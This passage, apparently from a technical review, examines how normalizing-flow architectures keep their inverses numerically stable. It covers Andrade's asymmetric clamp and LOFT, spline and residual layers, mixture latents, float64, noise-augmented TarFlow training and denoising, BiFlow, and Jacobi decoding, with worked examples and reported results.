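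Two other parts of the design directly help keep the inverse numerically stable. Ardizzone and colleagues replace Glow's learned 1×1 convolutions with random rotations that mix the channels and stay fixed during training. They lower the resolution with Haar wavelets, which turn each 2 × 2 square of pixels into its average and three differences. Both operations are orthogonal, meaning they preserve all distances, so their condition number is 1 and training cannot change it. They report that learned mixing brought little or no improvement over fixed rotations and made training less stable.

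### A clamp for the sampling direction

In variational inference, training itself draws samples from the flow, so very large samples disturb every update. Andrade (2024), in *Stable Training of Normalizing Flows for High-Dimensional Variational Inference*, explains how such samples arise. Let u be the largest factor by which any layer multiplies a coordinate on the way from noise to data, and let m be the largest size of the initial noise or of any shift. After r layers, no coordinate can exceed

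m · (1 + u + u² + … + uʳ)

If u is above 1, this limit grows exponentially with depth. Andrade therefore clamps the exponent asymmetrically, using the arctangent formula with α = 0.1 for positive outputs and α = 2 for negative ones.

His layers run from noise to data, so the clamp keeps the factor in that direction between 0.135 and 1.105. In the convention used here, the forward scale factor g is the reciprocal and lies between 0.905 and 7.39. The asymmetry makes a large difference in a deep flow. The table shows how much each design can stretch an error within a single coordinate through scaling alone:

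| Scale limit | Inverse, 1 layer | Inverse, 32 layers | Forward, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezed sigmoid, 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| Soft clamp, α = 1.9 | 6.7 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Andrade's clamp | 1.1 | 25 | 6 × 10²⁷ |

Andrade's flows have 64 layers that alternate between two halves of the coordinates, so each coordinate is scaled 32 times. His clamp tightly limits growth during sampling but allows enormous growth in the inverse direction. This suits variational inference, which can sum the log scale factors while generating a sample. It would be less suitable for a model that has to evaluate the density of given images, because that requires the inverse pass.

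Shifts can still make samples large, so Andrade adds a final layer called LOFT, for log soft extension. Values between −τ and τ pass through unchanged, and larger ones grow only logarithmically:

y = sign(z) · (min(|z|, τ) + log(max(|z| − τ, 0) + 1))

With his setting of τ = 100, LOFT maps 1,000,000 to 113.8. Its slope never exceeds 1, so it does not enlarge errors in samples. However, its inverse uses an exponential, which magnifies errors about a million times at 113.8 and overflows float32 above 188.7. Another layer, with learned scales and shifts, follows LOFT and can restore the range that the restrictions removed.

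Andrade tested the design on targets with up to 4,002 dimensions. The largest was a regression that distinguishes tumour tissue from normal tissue using 2,000 genes measured in 62 samples. Its prior pushes most coefficients towards zero but lets a few become very large. Compared with an earlier design that combined a tanh clamp with heavy-tailed noise, the modified flow raised the ELBO by around 20 percent on this problem and around 30 percent on synthetic data for the same kind of regression. Increasing the depth from 16 to 64 layers consistently improved the modified flow.

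The gain was much smaller on easier targets. Below 300 dimensions, most methods performed similarly. On a funnel-shaped distribution with 1,000 dimensions, an ordinary Real NVP had a Wasserstein distance of 7.06 from the target, and four modified versions had distances between 7.15 and 7.51, with standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.3. The restrictions therefore help most on targets where the flow would otherwise produce extreme samples. Andrade measured the quality of the fit and the magnitude of the samples, but not round-trip errors.

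### Additive layers with limited shifts

An additive layer has no scale factor to limit, but its shift network t can still be steep. Spectral normalization limits the steepness by dividing each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value. If the activation functions do not stretch distances either, t has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 1. The layer and its inverse then stretch distances by at most a factor of about 2 for all inputs.

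This limit can also fail in a deep flow. Suppose a flow has two coordinates and its layers alternately add each coordinate to the other, so that t(x) = x. Two layers together map (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂). After 32 layers, the map stretches some displacements by a factor of about 4.9 million, and because its determinant is 1, the inverse stretches others by the same factor. The bound of 2³² is almost 900 times larger than the actual factor, but an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ can still grow to about 0.3. A designer who needs a guarantee for a deep additive flow must make t considerably less steep than t(x) = x.

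The drawback of additive layers is that they change volume by the same factor for every input. On CIFAR-10 this worsened the likelihood by only 0.04 bits per dimension, but fixing TarFlow's scale factors at 1 more than tripled its FID. Ardizzone describes a compromise called GIN, in which the scale factors of each layer must multiply to 1, as in iVPF. GIN can represent more than an additive flow, but its inverse can still divide by small scale factors.

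### Splines with identity tails

A spline layer keeps the coupling structure but replaces the straight line g · x + t with a flexible increasing curve. *Neural Spline Flows* (Durkan, Bekasov et al., 2019) builds this curve from pieces, each a ratio of two quadratic functions. A network takes the kept half as input and computes the points where the pieces meet, called knots, and the slope of the curve at each knot.

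Consider the piece between the knots (a, A) and (b, B), with slopes p and q at its ends. Let v = (B − A)/(b − a) be its average slope, and let ξ = (x − a)/(b − a) be the position of x within the piece. Then

y = A + (B − A) · [v·ξ² + p·ξ(1 − ξ)] / [v + (p + q − 2v)·ξ(1 − ξ)]

The curve always increases if v, p and q are positive. For example, take a piece from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with slopes p = 0.5 and q = 1. The input 0.5 gives 0.375/0.875, or 3/7. To invert the layer, a program finds the piece that contains y and solves a quadratic equation for ξ. For y = 3/7 the equation is

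2ξ² + 5ξ − 3 = 0

and its only solution between 0 and 1 is ξ = 0.5, which recovers the input. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the curve's slopes.

Identity tails make the spline layer stable for large values. The layer leaves values outside an interval from −K to K unchanged and maps the interval onto itself. A coordinate that starts inside the interval therefore stays inside through any number of spline layers, and one outside keeps its value, so spline layers alone cannot make values overflow. This fits the image-restoration tests of Hong and colleagues, where splines removed every Inf pixel. Other layers in such networks can still enlarge values.

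The inverse can still lose digits within the interval, because a nearly flat piece merges neighbouring inputs just as a small scale factor does. Setting a minimum slope at the knots does not fully prevent this. If v = 1 and both knot slopes are 1,000, the slope in the middle of the piece is only 0.002, so the inverse magnifies errors there 500-fold. Guaranteeing a limit on this magnification requires a maximum slope at the knots as well as a minimum. Even without these bounds, a coordinate that starts inside the interval cannot move by more than 2K in a round trip through coupling layers that use only these splines, unless the arithmetic fails.

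Splines need more computation and memory than affine layers. A curve with eight pieces takes 23 network outputs per coordinate, compared with two for an affine layer, and the image-restoration flows took about twice as long to train with splines. Spline layers also cannot reshape anything outside the interval, so K has to be large enough to cover the data. Ardizzone judges that elaborate coupling functions in general bring diminishing returns for the resources they use. That judgement is about how well the models fit, so it does not count against splines where overflow is the main problem.

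### Residual layers and the checkerboard test

A Residual Flow layer, y = x + h(x), changes all coordinates at once. The Lipschitz constant L of h must be below 1. The layer then multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L, so its inverse multiplies distances by at most 1/(1 − L). Unlike the limits for affine layers, this bound holds for all inputs and includes the effect of every coordinate on every other.

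To invert the layer, a program starts from the guess x₀ = y and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = y − h(xₖ)

Each iteration multiplies the error of the guess by at most L, because the new error is the difference between h(x) and h(xₖ). For h(x) = 0.5 · sin(x) and x = 1, the output is 1.421, and successive guesses are 1.421, 0.926, 1.021, 0.994 and 1.002. Later iterations also correct earlier rounding errors, since the method converges from any starting point.

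The number of repetitions depends strongly on L. In the worst case, reducing the error a million-fold takes 20 repetitions for L = 0.5, 62 for L = 0.8 and 684 for L = 0.98. The CelebA model of Behrmann and colleagues has L = 0.98, so five repetitions can leave 90 percent of the initial error in a layer, which explains the model's visibly wrong reconstructions.

The Jacobian of h is not triangular either, so the log-determinant requires an infinite series:

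log det(I + J) = tr(J) − tr(J²)/2 + tr(J³)/3 − …

Here J is the Jacobian of h, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A program avoids building J by estimating each trace as vᵀJᵏv, where v is a random vector. The CelebA model used one random vector. The noise in this estimate can average out over a training run, but it affects the density computed for an individual image. A residual layer therefore lacks two advantages of coupling layers: an exact density that takes little compute and a fast inverse.

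In return, it handled unfamiliar inputs better in the checkerboard test. Besides the affine flow that returned NaN densities, Behrmann and colleagues trained two others with 100 blocks on the same data, and they measured round-trip errors on and around the board:

| Flow | Inverse outside the board | Learned density |
|---|---|---|
| Affine, ordinary sigmoid | fails | NaN in places |
| Affine, scale from 0.5 to 1 | better, but still explodes | finite, with steep slopes |
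| Residual Flow, L = 0.8 | small errors everywhere tested | smoother |

The failure of the restricted affine model is consistent with the arithmetic above. If the blocks alternate between the coordinates, each coordinate is scaled 50 times, and 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. The Residual Flow's corresponding bound is larger, at 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, so worst-case bounds cannot explain why the Residual Flow did better. A likelier reason is that the factors in each residual layer stay between 0.2 and 1.8 everywhere, while the stretching in an affine layer can keep growing as the inputs move away from the data. The test used deliberately oversized models on one artificial dataset. Its results and the CIFAR-10 model's finite reconstructions are good evidence that residual layers are more robust on unfamiliar inputs, but not that every deep Residual Flow is accurate.

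Continuous flows extend this idea. *Structure Preserving Deep Learning* (Celledoni, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2020) treats a residual layer as one step of a numerical method for solving a differential equation. If the equation's velocity function has Lipschitz constant L, then following the solution for a time T, forwards or backwards, stretches distances between points by at most a factor of e^(LT).

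Celledoni and colleagues also discuss equations that bring neighbouring points closer together, which makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. In a flow, this contraction risks numerical instability because the inverse has to move the points apart again.

### Mixtures and random steps

The remedies so far restrict the map. Another approach makes the map's task easier by giving the noise as many clusters as the data. Hagemann and Neumayer (2020), in *Stabilizing Invertible Neural Networks Using Mixture Models*, first prove how strongly an inverse must stretch if it splits ordinary Gaussian noise into two clusters. Suppose the clusters are a distance D apart, each holds at least ½ − δ/2 of the probability, and the latent points are within a Wasserstein distance ε of Gaussian noise in n dimensions. For small δ and ε,

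Lip(F⁻¹) ≥ D / (2C) · (δ + ε^(n/(n+1)))^(−1/n)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the map. The proof looks at where the clusters land in latent space. If they landed far apart, there would be a ball between them that Gaussian noise fills but almost no latent points reach, and the fit would be worse than ε. The two clusters must therefore land close together, and the inverse has to pull them apart again.

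The bound is much weaker in high dimensions. With δ = 0, a fit 100 times better raises the bound tenfold in one dimension but by only 5 percent in 100 dimensions. The isoperimetric estimate given earlier does not weaken with dimension, so the small increase comes from the method of proof rather than from a safer inverse.

Hagemann and Neumayer then replace the single Gaussian with a mixture of several. They study inverse problems, in which the flow has to find all the causes x that could explain a measurement y. The measurement determines how the noise is divided among the Gaussians:

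z ~ Σᵢ pᵢ(y) · N(μᵢ, σ²I)

A second network computes the probabilities pᵢ(y), while the centres μᵢ and the variance σ² stay fixed. If the mixture matches the data exactly, the flow can be the identity map, which does not stretch anything.

A mixture that does not match the data can still give the inverse a very steep slope. Hagemann and Neumayer state that if the noise consists of two Gaussians at ±1 with variance 0.1, the inverse can reproduce data clusters at ±1 exactly, with a slope that stays bounded as the clusters narrow. This contradicts the one-dimensional formula, in which the slope at zero is the noise density there divided by the data density. For clusters with a standard deviation of 0.1, these densities are 0.0085 and 7.7 × 10⁻²², so the slope is about 10¹⁹. With a single standard Gaussian as the noise, it would be about 5 × 10²⁰, which is not much worse.

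The mixture helps for a different reason. Only 1.3 percent of its noise lies within 0.3 of zero, compared with 24 percent for a standard Gaussian, so a map with a moderate slope leaves far fewer samples in the gap.

The experiments support this more modest claim. In one experiment, eight clusters in four colours lie on a circle, and the flow has to generate points of a given colour. With ordinary noise, the red samples formed one connected region, with many points between the true clusters. Under a strong penalty on the network weights, which limits the Lipschitz constant, the ordinary model could not separate the clusters at all. The mixture separated them, and the learned probabilities matched the number of clusters of each colour almost perfectly.

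In another experiment, the flow had to find joint angles that bring a robot arm to a given position. Hagemann and Neumayer checked the answers by computing where the arm would end up. The mixture reduced the mean squared error from 0.009 to 0.0003 for a position with two groups of solutions, but increased it from 0.0003 to 0.0011 for a position with one group. These results cover only two positions, and the paper does not report measured Lipschitz constants or round-trip errors.

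Training a mixture is also harder. Choosing one Gaussian at random is a discrete step with no useful derivative, so training uses a smooth approximation that blends the centres. The flow and the probability network can converge to a poor division of the noise. To reduce this risk, Hagemann and Neumayer clamp the scales and shifts and penalize large weights. For handwritten zeros and eights, the model separated the digits cleanly only after they also derived the centres from the untrained network's outputs. Andrade adds that a complex noise distribution increases the computation needed for training and seems to help only if it resembles the target.

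In *Stochastic Normalizing Flows* (2020), Wu, Köhler and Noé alternate invertible layers with short runs of random sampling moves, which can carry a point out of an improbable region without a steep map. Continuously indexed flows use an additional random number to choose each layer's map. In both designs, many random paths can lead to the same sample, so computing its exact density would require integrating over all of them. Stochastic flows instead compute importance weights from the probabilities of whole paths, and continuously indexed flows are trained on a lower bound of the likelihood.

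### Higher precision

Float64 has 29 more significant bits than float32, which makes each rounding error about 540 million times smaller. Errors therefore take more layers to reach a given size, and the number of extra layers depends on how fast they grow. It is about nine in the example with scale factor 0.1, 29 if each inverse layer doubles errors, and 110 if each multiplies them by 1.2. With a growth factor of 1.2, float64 would reduce the image error of 2.4 estimated earlier for Glow to about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

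Higher precision works well against numerical error that grows slowly, but poorly against an exploding inverse. It leaves the learned map unchanged, so it doesn't reduce expressiveness or require a new architecture.

Float64 doubles memory use and is much slower than float32 on many graphics cards. The RTX 6000 Ada that Andrade used runs float64 arithmetic at about one sixty-fourth of its float32 speed. He still trained every flow in float64 and lists this among the choices that stable training depended on. The slower arithmetic was practical because his scale and shift networks had a single hidden layer of 100 units. For an image model with hundreds of millions of parameters, float64 may be practical only for sampling or for checking suspicious results.

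A program could also use float64 only for the coupling arithmetic and run the scale and shift networks in float32. The networks account for most of the computation, while the multiplications and additions that lose digits are few. This would work as long as the forward and inverse passes give the networks identical float32 inputs. If a value that the layer leaves unchanged lies very close to the midpoint between two adjacent float32 numbers, a tiny error can change which one it rounds to, and the inverse then uses a slightly different scale and shift.

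### What a Lipschitz limit rules out

A limit on the whole flow makes some distributions impossible to fit. *On the Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* (Verine, Negrevergne et al., 2021) identifies distributions that flows approximate badly when their forward and inverse directions both have a fixed Lipschitz limit, and proves lower bounds on the remaining total variation distance. One remedy it discusses is a more complex noise distribution, as in the mixtures above.

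A limit on the forward direction rules out very concentrated data. If F stretches distances by at most a factor of L, it maps a ball of radius R into a ball of radius L · R. The model cannot give the first ball more probability than Gaussian noise gives to a ball of radius L · R around the origin. In the plane, that probability is

1 − exp(−(L · R)²/2)

Suppose half the data lie within 0.01 of one point and L = 10. The model can then place at most 0.5 percent of its probability there, so the total variation distance between the model and the data is at least 0.495. Flows need a larger L in high dimensions, because Gaussian noise rarely falls near the origin. For images with 3,072 pixel values, a flow needs L of at least 55 to place half its probability within a distance of 1 from a single image.

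Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the inverse forces some samples to fall between clusters. By the isoperimetric estimate, for a gap of width 4, an inverse with a Lipschitz constant of 10 puts at least about 16 percent of its samples in the gap. With a constant of 1,000, the minimum is 0.16 percent. The looser limit loses about three decimal digits of accuracy, which is tolerable in float32. A useful compromise can therefore exist even when an exact fit would need a slope of 10⁷ or more.

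The same limit excludes heavy tails, in which extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian. If the inverse stretches distances by at most L, a sample can be far from the centre only if its noise point was at least 1/L times as far out, and Gaussian noise almost never falls that far out. Heavy-tailed noise, such as Student-t noise, avoids this problem, and Andrade's best results on the regressions came from a flow that combined Student-t noise with LOFT. But beyond τ, LOFT turns the power-law decay of Student-t noise into faster exponential decay, which keeps samples stable but makes the tail lighter.

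The trade-off depends on how accurate the fit must be, because the 2026 theorem of Schönlieb and Iske removes the barrier if the constant can grow with the required accuracy. The theorem does not give the constant that a good image model needs. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the restricted model fitted the test images as well as the ordinary affine model did, which suggests that ordinary affine layers use more extreme scales than a good likelihood requires.

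## Training on noisy data and replacing the exact inverse

The transformer flows of 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the affine formula and change the training data instead. At each training step, the program adds Gaussian noise to an image x:

y = x + σε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise and σ is the noise level. The flow learns the distribution of the noisy images y, so a further step has to remove the noise from its samples. Some newer designs also replace the exact inverse with a faster approximation when generating images.

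### A floor under the training loss

On a finite training set, the ordinary likelihood can grow without bound as the scale factors grow. Noise puts an end to this. The noisy versions of one image x follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x, with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. No model can give these versions a higher average log density than that Gaussian itself does. The average of −log p_X(y) is therefore at least the Gaussian's entropy:

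(d/2) · log(2πeσ²)

The training loss leaves out the constant (d/2) · log(2π), so

average loss ≥ d/2 + d · log σ

The limit is the same for every image, so it holds for the whole training set. *Normalizing Flow Maps* proves a version of the limit for training that mixes noise levels, which replaces log σ with its average over the levels.

With noise of σ = 0.05, the loss cannot fall below about −2.5 nats per coordinate, or −30,700 nats for a 64 × 64 colour image. Without noise, σ is zero and log σ is minus infinity, so this lower limit disappears.

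The limit also restrains the scale factors. In a well-fitted flow, the Gaussian term ½‖z‖² averages about d/2, so the average log-determinant is at most d · log(1/σ). The geometric mean of the Jacobian's singular values is then typically at most 1/σ, or 20 for σ = 0.05. If the kept half of the clean data exactly determines the changed half, adding noise lowers the best scale factor for a single affine layer from infinity to at most 20, because the kept half doesn't determine the noise added to the changed half.

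In *The Coupling Within*, Berthelot, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how close TarFlow comes to this limit. They encoded two noisy copies of the same 64 × 64 ImageNet image and compared the distance between the latent points with the distance between the copies. The ratios below follow from their average distances. The limit is 1/σ because even two unrelated latent points are only 1/σ times as far apart as the copies.

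| Noise level σ | Latent distance divided by input distance | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 31 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 5 |

The trained flows use most of the stretching that the noise allows. In float32, stretching by a factor of 17 loses little more than one decimal digit of precision, although these factors are averages and the stretching could be much stronger in a few directions. For flows trained on compressed versions of 256 × 256 images, the factor at σ = 0.05 was only 7.4.

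### What noise leaves exposed

Training on noisy data limits how large the forward scale factors can get, which makes the forward direction, used to compute likelihoods, more stable. It doesn't stop the factors from becoming small, which is when the inverse fails.

Adding a little noise to the training data barely helps in the earlier example of two clusters at ±3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The exact noise-to-data map has a slope of 3.3 × 10⁷ between the clusters, and adding noise with σ = 0.05 only lowers it to 2.8 × 10⁷. With σ = 0.5, the slope falls to about 5,700 because the noise is as wide as the clusters and starts to fill the gap between them.

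A finite training set has the same problem on a larger scale. A model could place one narrow Gaussian around each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. At σ = 0.05 these Gaussians barely overlap, and the model's loss would be only log(1,280,000), or about 14 nats, above the floor. But the model would consist of isolated clusters, and its inverse would have to be extremely steep. The loss does not rule out this solution, though trained networks probably remain far from it.

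Noise may still help the inverse indirectly. Zhai and colleagues point out that without it, training covers only as many latent points as there are images, while sampling draws from the whole Gaussian. Noise spreads each image over many latent points, so the networks that compute scales and shifts see a wider range of inputs. This doesn't guarantee stability, since Behrmann and colleagues found that two affine models produced NaNs on some inputs within the range of their training noise.

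*Normalizing Flow Maps* reports that training with noise prevents the numerical loss of invertibility, but it also lists a CIFAR-10 flow trained without noise as still invertible, though with much worse images. The case for noise therefore rests more on image quality and stable training than on measurements of how well the inverse recovers the input.

### Cleaning the samples

A flow trained on noisy images generates noisy images. Zhai and colleagues clean them with Tweedie's formula, which gives the average of all clean images x that could have produced a noisy image y. The density q(y) of the noisy images is an average of Gaussian densities centred on the clean ones. Differentiating it and dividing by q(y) gives

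σ² ∇ log q(y) = E[x | y] − y

and therefore

E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log q(y)

TarFlow uses its own density in place of q, so it needs no second network. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the whole flow.

Averaging makes the result too smooth. If x is Gaussian with standard deviation 2 and the noise has standard deviation 1, then the variance of y is 5, the gradient is −y/5, and the formula returns 0.8y. The cleaned values have a standard deviation of 1.79 instead of 2. Fine detail loses a larger share of its contrast. With σ = 0.05, detail with a standard deviation of 0.02 keeps only 37 percent.

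The flow's likelihood describes y, not the cleaned image. To get the density of the cleaned image, a program would also need the determinant of the denoising step's Jacobian,

I + σ² ∇² log q(y)

For a 64 × 64 colour image, this matrix has 151 million entries and no triangular structure. The step also may not be invertible. With the exact q, its Jacobian equals the covariance of x given y, divided by σ². This Jacobian is close to zero in directions where clean images hardly vary, so the step can map many noisy images to almost the same clean one.

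### The noise dilemma

For pixel values from −1 to 1, Zhai and colleagues found that a noise level of about 0.05 gave the best image quality. This is about six brightness steps and more than twenty times the standard deviation of uniform dequantization noise.

*Normalizing Flow Maps* tested several levels on CIFAR-10 with an improved version of TarFlow from Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow*. The table gives FID scores with guidance:

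| Noise level | Noisy samples | After denoising |
|---|---|---|
| none | not applicable | 40.8 |
| 0.05 | 48.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 79.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 122.3 | 11.5 |
| 0.3 | 165.4 | 15.2 |

The value in the first row is for samples that needed no denoising. Training with noise at 0.05 improves the score sixfold, but only after the denoising formula has removed the noise from the samples.

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues described a trade-off they called the noise dilemma. Their flows produced rich textures but poor overall structure when trained with little noise, and training tended to be unstable. Adding more noise corrected the structure but left the cleaned images blurry.

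Iterative TarFlow is a single network trained on a range of noise levels. The lowest level is 0.01, and the highest is 0.3 for 64 × 64 images, 0.5 for 128 × 128 and 0.7 for 256 × 256. The model generates an image at the highest level and then removes the noise in steps. Each step computes the gradient of the log density at the current noise level, moves the image a short way along it, and lowers the level. Images look good after five steps, and ten steps give the best FID.

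Denoising in small steps avoids much of the blur that comes from moving directly to the average of all plausible images. In a test at noise level 0.3, a TarFlow with one-step denoising had an FID of 5.22. Cleaning the same model's samples with the iterative denoiser lowered this to 2.08, close to iterative TarFlow's 2.05. The improvement therefore came from the denoising rather than from better noisy images.

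Chen and colleagues report these FID scores for models that work directly on pixels. The last column gives the best diffusion model in each comparison.

| ImageNet size | TarFlow | Iterative TarFlow | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 2.66 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| 128 × 128 | 5.03 | 2.44 | 1.94 |
| 256 × 256 | 5.56 | 3.32 | 1.38 |

The models differ in size, and published TarFlow scores vary. *Normalizing Flow Maps* quotes 2.90 for a smaller 64 × 64 model but reports failing to reproduce it.

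Some of the 256 × 256 samples had entirely black backgrounds. Others were blurry, with a distortion in the bottom right corner, where generation begins. Chen and colleagues suspect that the first patch, which is not conditioned on any earlier patches, often falls outside the training distribution and causes errors in the later ones. Rounding errors would spread from patch to patch in the same way, but in this explanation the error starts in the learned model.

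Iterative denoising does not solve the likelihood problem. Each step uses a gradient of the flow's log density, so the density of the final image depends on second derivatives along the whole path. The backward passes also take a lot of GPU memory.

### Likelihoods for clean images

*Normalizing Flow Maps* aims to generate clean images whose likelihood the flow can still compute exactly. Its likelihood-trained variant, NFM-D, gives the network the noise level t as an extra input and trains it on

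x_t = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

For CIFAR-10, t is uniform between 0 and 0.1; for 64 × 64 ImageNet, it is uniform between 0 and 0.15. Setting t to 0 during generation gives a clean sample without a denoising step, and the usual change-of-variables formula gives the sample's density.

The training loss still has a floor, even though t can come arbitrarily close to 0. The average of log t between 0 and 0.1 is log 0.1 − 1, so the floor is the same as for a constant noise level of about 0.037. This floor applies only to the loss averaged over noise levels. At t = 0.0001, the best scale factors can still be enormous, but training rarely samples levels that low.

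On 64 × 64 ImageNet, NFM-D provided exact likelihoods for its clean samples without losing quality. Its FID was 4.59, compared with 4.89 for an improved TarFlow of similar size that used noise and denoising. Exact likelihoods also helped it with molecules. For hexa-alanine, the Wasserstein distance between its energies and the reference energies after reweighting was 0.33, compared with 1.19 for the TarFlow sampler of Tan and colleagues.

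The regression variant, NFM-R, produced better images but could lose its numerical inverse. If it does, a program can still compute the density of a sample while generating it, because the network runs from noise to data. But the program cannot reliably encode a given image into noise, so it cannot compute how changing the weights would change that image's likelihood, which some fine-tuning methods require.

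To repair the inverse for CIFAR-10, the developers added noise of level 0.5 to the training images, reduced it linearly to zero over the first 300 of 960 epochs, and used float64 at inference. They do not explain in detail why this works. The early noise may give the data some spread in every direction, so that the network starts with a map that does not flatten its input, and later training may keep much of that structure. The floor on the likelihood cannot be the reason, because a regression loss is never negative anyway.

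Fine-tuning the repaired model had modest results. In the green-frog experiment, the repaired NFM-R's images changed only slightly, while NFM-D's shifted clearly towards green in float32. On the molecule tri-alanine, the two variants' raw samples were about equally good, but after reweighting, NFM-D's were better, with an energy distance of 0.15 compared with 0.54 for NFM-R. *Normalizing Flow Maps* attributes the difference to NFM-D's better likelihoods.

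### A separate network for the way back

Bidirectional Normalizing Flow, or BiFlow, drops the exact inverse. Lu and colleagues first train an improved TarFlow as usual, to map noisy images to latent points. They then freeze it and train a second network to map each latent point back to the clean image. This network does not have to be invertible, so it can process all patches at once and remove the noise in the same pass.

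The table compares three ways of training the second network, with results for compressed 256 × 256 ImageNet images without guidance. The first compares only the network's final output with the original image. The second also trains its intermediate values to match those of the flow, block by block. The third, hidden alignment, makes the same comparison but first passes the network's intermediate values through small learned layers, so the network can represent the image differently from the flow.

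| Way back to the image | FID | Mean squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse with denoising | 44.5 | not reported |
| Final output only | 43.4 | 0.115 |
| Matching intermediate values | 55.0 | 0.156 |
| Hidden alignment | 36.9 | 0.111 |

The reconstruction error is large. The flow's input contains noise of level 0.3, so an exact inverse without denoising would have a mean squared error of 0.09. If the reported errors use the same scale, even the best learned network has a slightly larger error. Its samples score better on FID because FID measures how realistic images look, not how accurately the network recovers a particular image.

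The final BiFlow model reached an FID of 2.39 with 133 million parameters. The exact inverse scored 6.83 for a flow of similar size and 4.54 for a flow with 690 million parameters. Most of this gain comes from the training loss. With a squared-error loss alone, BiFlow scored 6.79, hardly better than the exact inverse. Adding losses that compare images using features from two pretrained image-recognition networks lowered this to 2.46. These losses are easy to use with BiFlow because it produces a finished image in one pass. But FID also compares features from an image classifier, so part of the gain may come from the loss being similar to the score.

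The speed advantage does not depend on the loss. The exact inverse of the smaller flow takes 256 sequential steps in each of eight blocks. On one GPU, it took 129 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.15 for BiFlow. Including the 2.7 milliseconds to decompress the image, BiFlow was 27 times as fast.

Sampling in BiFlow never divides by a scale factor, so an exploding inverse can no longer produce NaN pixels. However, BiFlow no longer provides exact reconstruction or the likelihood of its own samples. The frozen flow can still compute the density of an image with noise added, but only under the flow's distribution rather than that of the second network's images.

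Lu and colleagues also had to control the flow's intermediate values, which otherwise grew throughout training and differed greatly in size between blocks. They clipped the shifts and log scale factors, to between −1 and 1 in the smaller models. With that range, scaling alone can enlarge an error in one coordinate by a factor of at most e⁸, or about 3,000, over eight blocks. Clipping improved the exact inverse's FID from 7.05 to 6.83 and BiFlow's from 12.33 to 6.79.

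Berthelot and colleagues also use a frozen TarFlow, but they use it to train a flow-matching model, which learns to move along a straight line from noise to an image. Ordinary flow matching pairs each image with random noise, but they pair each image with its TarFlow latent point. The resulting paths were about half as curved, so a solver needs fewer steps to follow them. The new model produced better images than the TarFlow used to train it and generated them orders of magnitude faster. But it has no built-in inverse, and computing its density requires integrating along the path.

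### Solving for all patches at once

Jacobi decoding keeps the trained flow but computes its inverse in parallel. It starts with a guess for every patch, then updates all the patches at once, computing each from the previous guesses for the patches before it.

Take three coordinates with the inverse xᵢ = zᵢ + 0.5 · xᵢ₋₁, where every z is 1 and the first coordinate passes through unchanged. Starting from zeros, the guesses are:

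| Iteration | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Each iteration brings at least one more patch to its final value, so L patches need at most L iterations. The method saves time when all patches converge in far fewer iterations.

*Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows by Selective Jacobi Decoding* applies this to TarFlow. The first block in the sampling order depends strongly on the exact earlier patches, so it still runs sequentially. In the other blocks, iteration stops when every value changes by less than 0.5 between two iterations. For 256 × 256 animal faces, these blocks needed between four and seven iterations on average, instead of 1,023 sequential steps.

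| Dataset | Speedup | FID, sequential | FID, Jacobi | Mean squared round-trip error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6× | 9.71 | 10.20 | 0.00636 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.7× | 8.22 | 8.19 | 0.00313 |
| AFHQ | 4.5× | 15.42 | 15.44 | 0.00122 |

The method gains this speed by approximating the inverse. A small change between iterations does not prove that the result is close to the exact inverse. For example, with the inverse xᵢ = zᵢ + a · xᵢ₋₁ and a above 1, an error in the starting guess grows by a factor of a per iteration as it moves along the sequence, and disappears only when it passes the last patch. The paper proves that convergence is superlinear near the solution, so the errors eventually shrink ever faster, but they can still grow before that. The low iteration counts are better evidence than this proof that trained TarFlow models behave well on typical samples.

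Unlike BiFlow, Jacobi decoding lets the user choose the accuracy after training. A lower threshold means more iterations and a smaller error, and after L iterations the result matches the sequential inverse up to rounding. The samples also remain close to those of the original flow, so the flow's likelihood still approximately describes them. An importance-weighting program would need a threshold much lower than 0.5, because even half a nat matters there.
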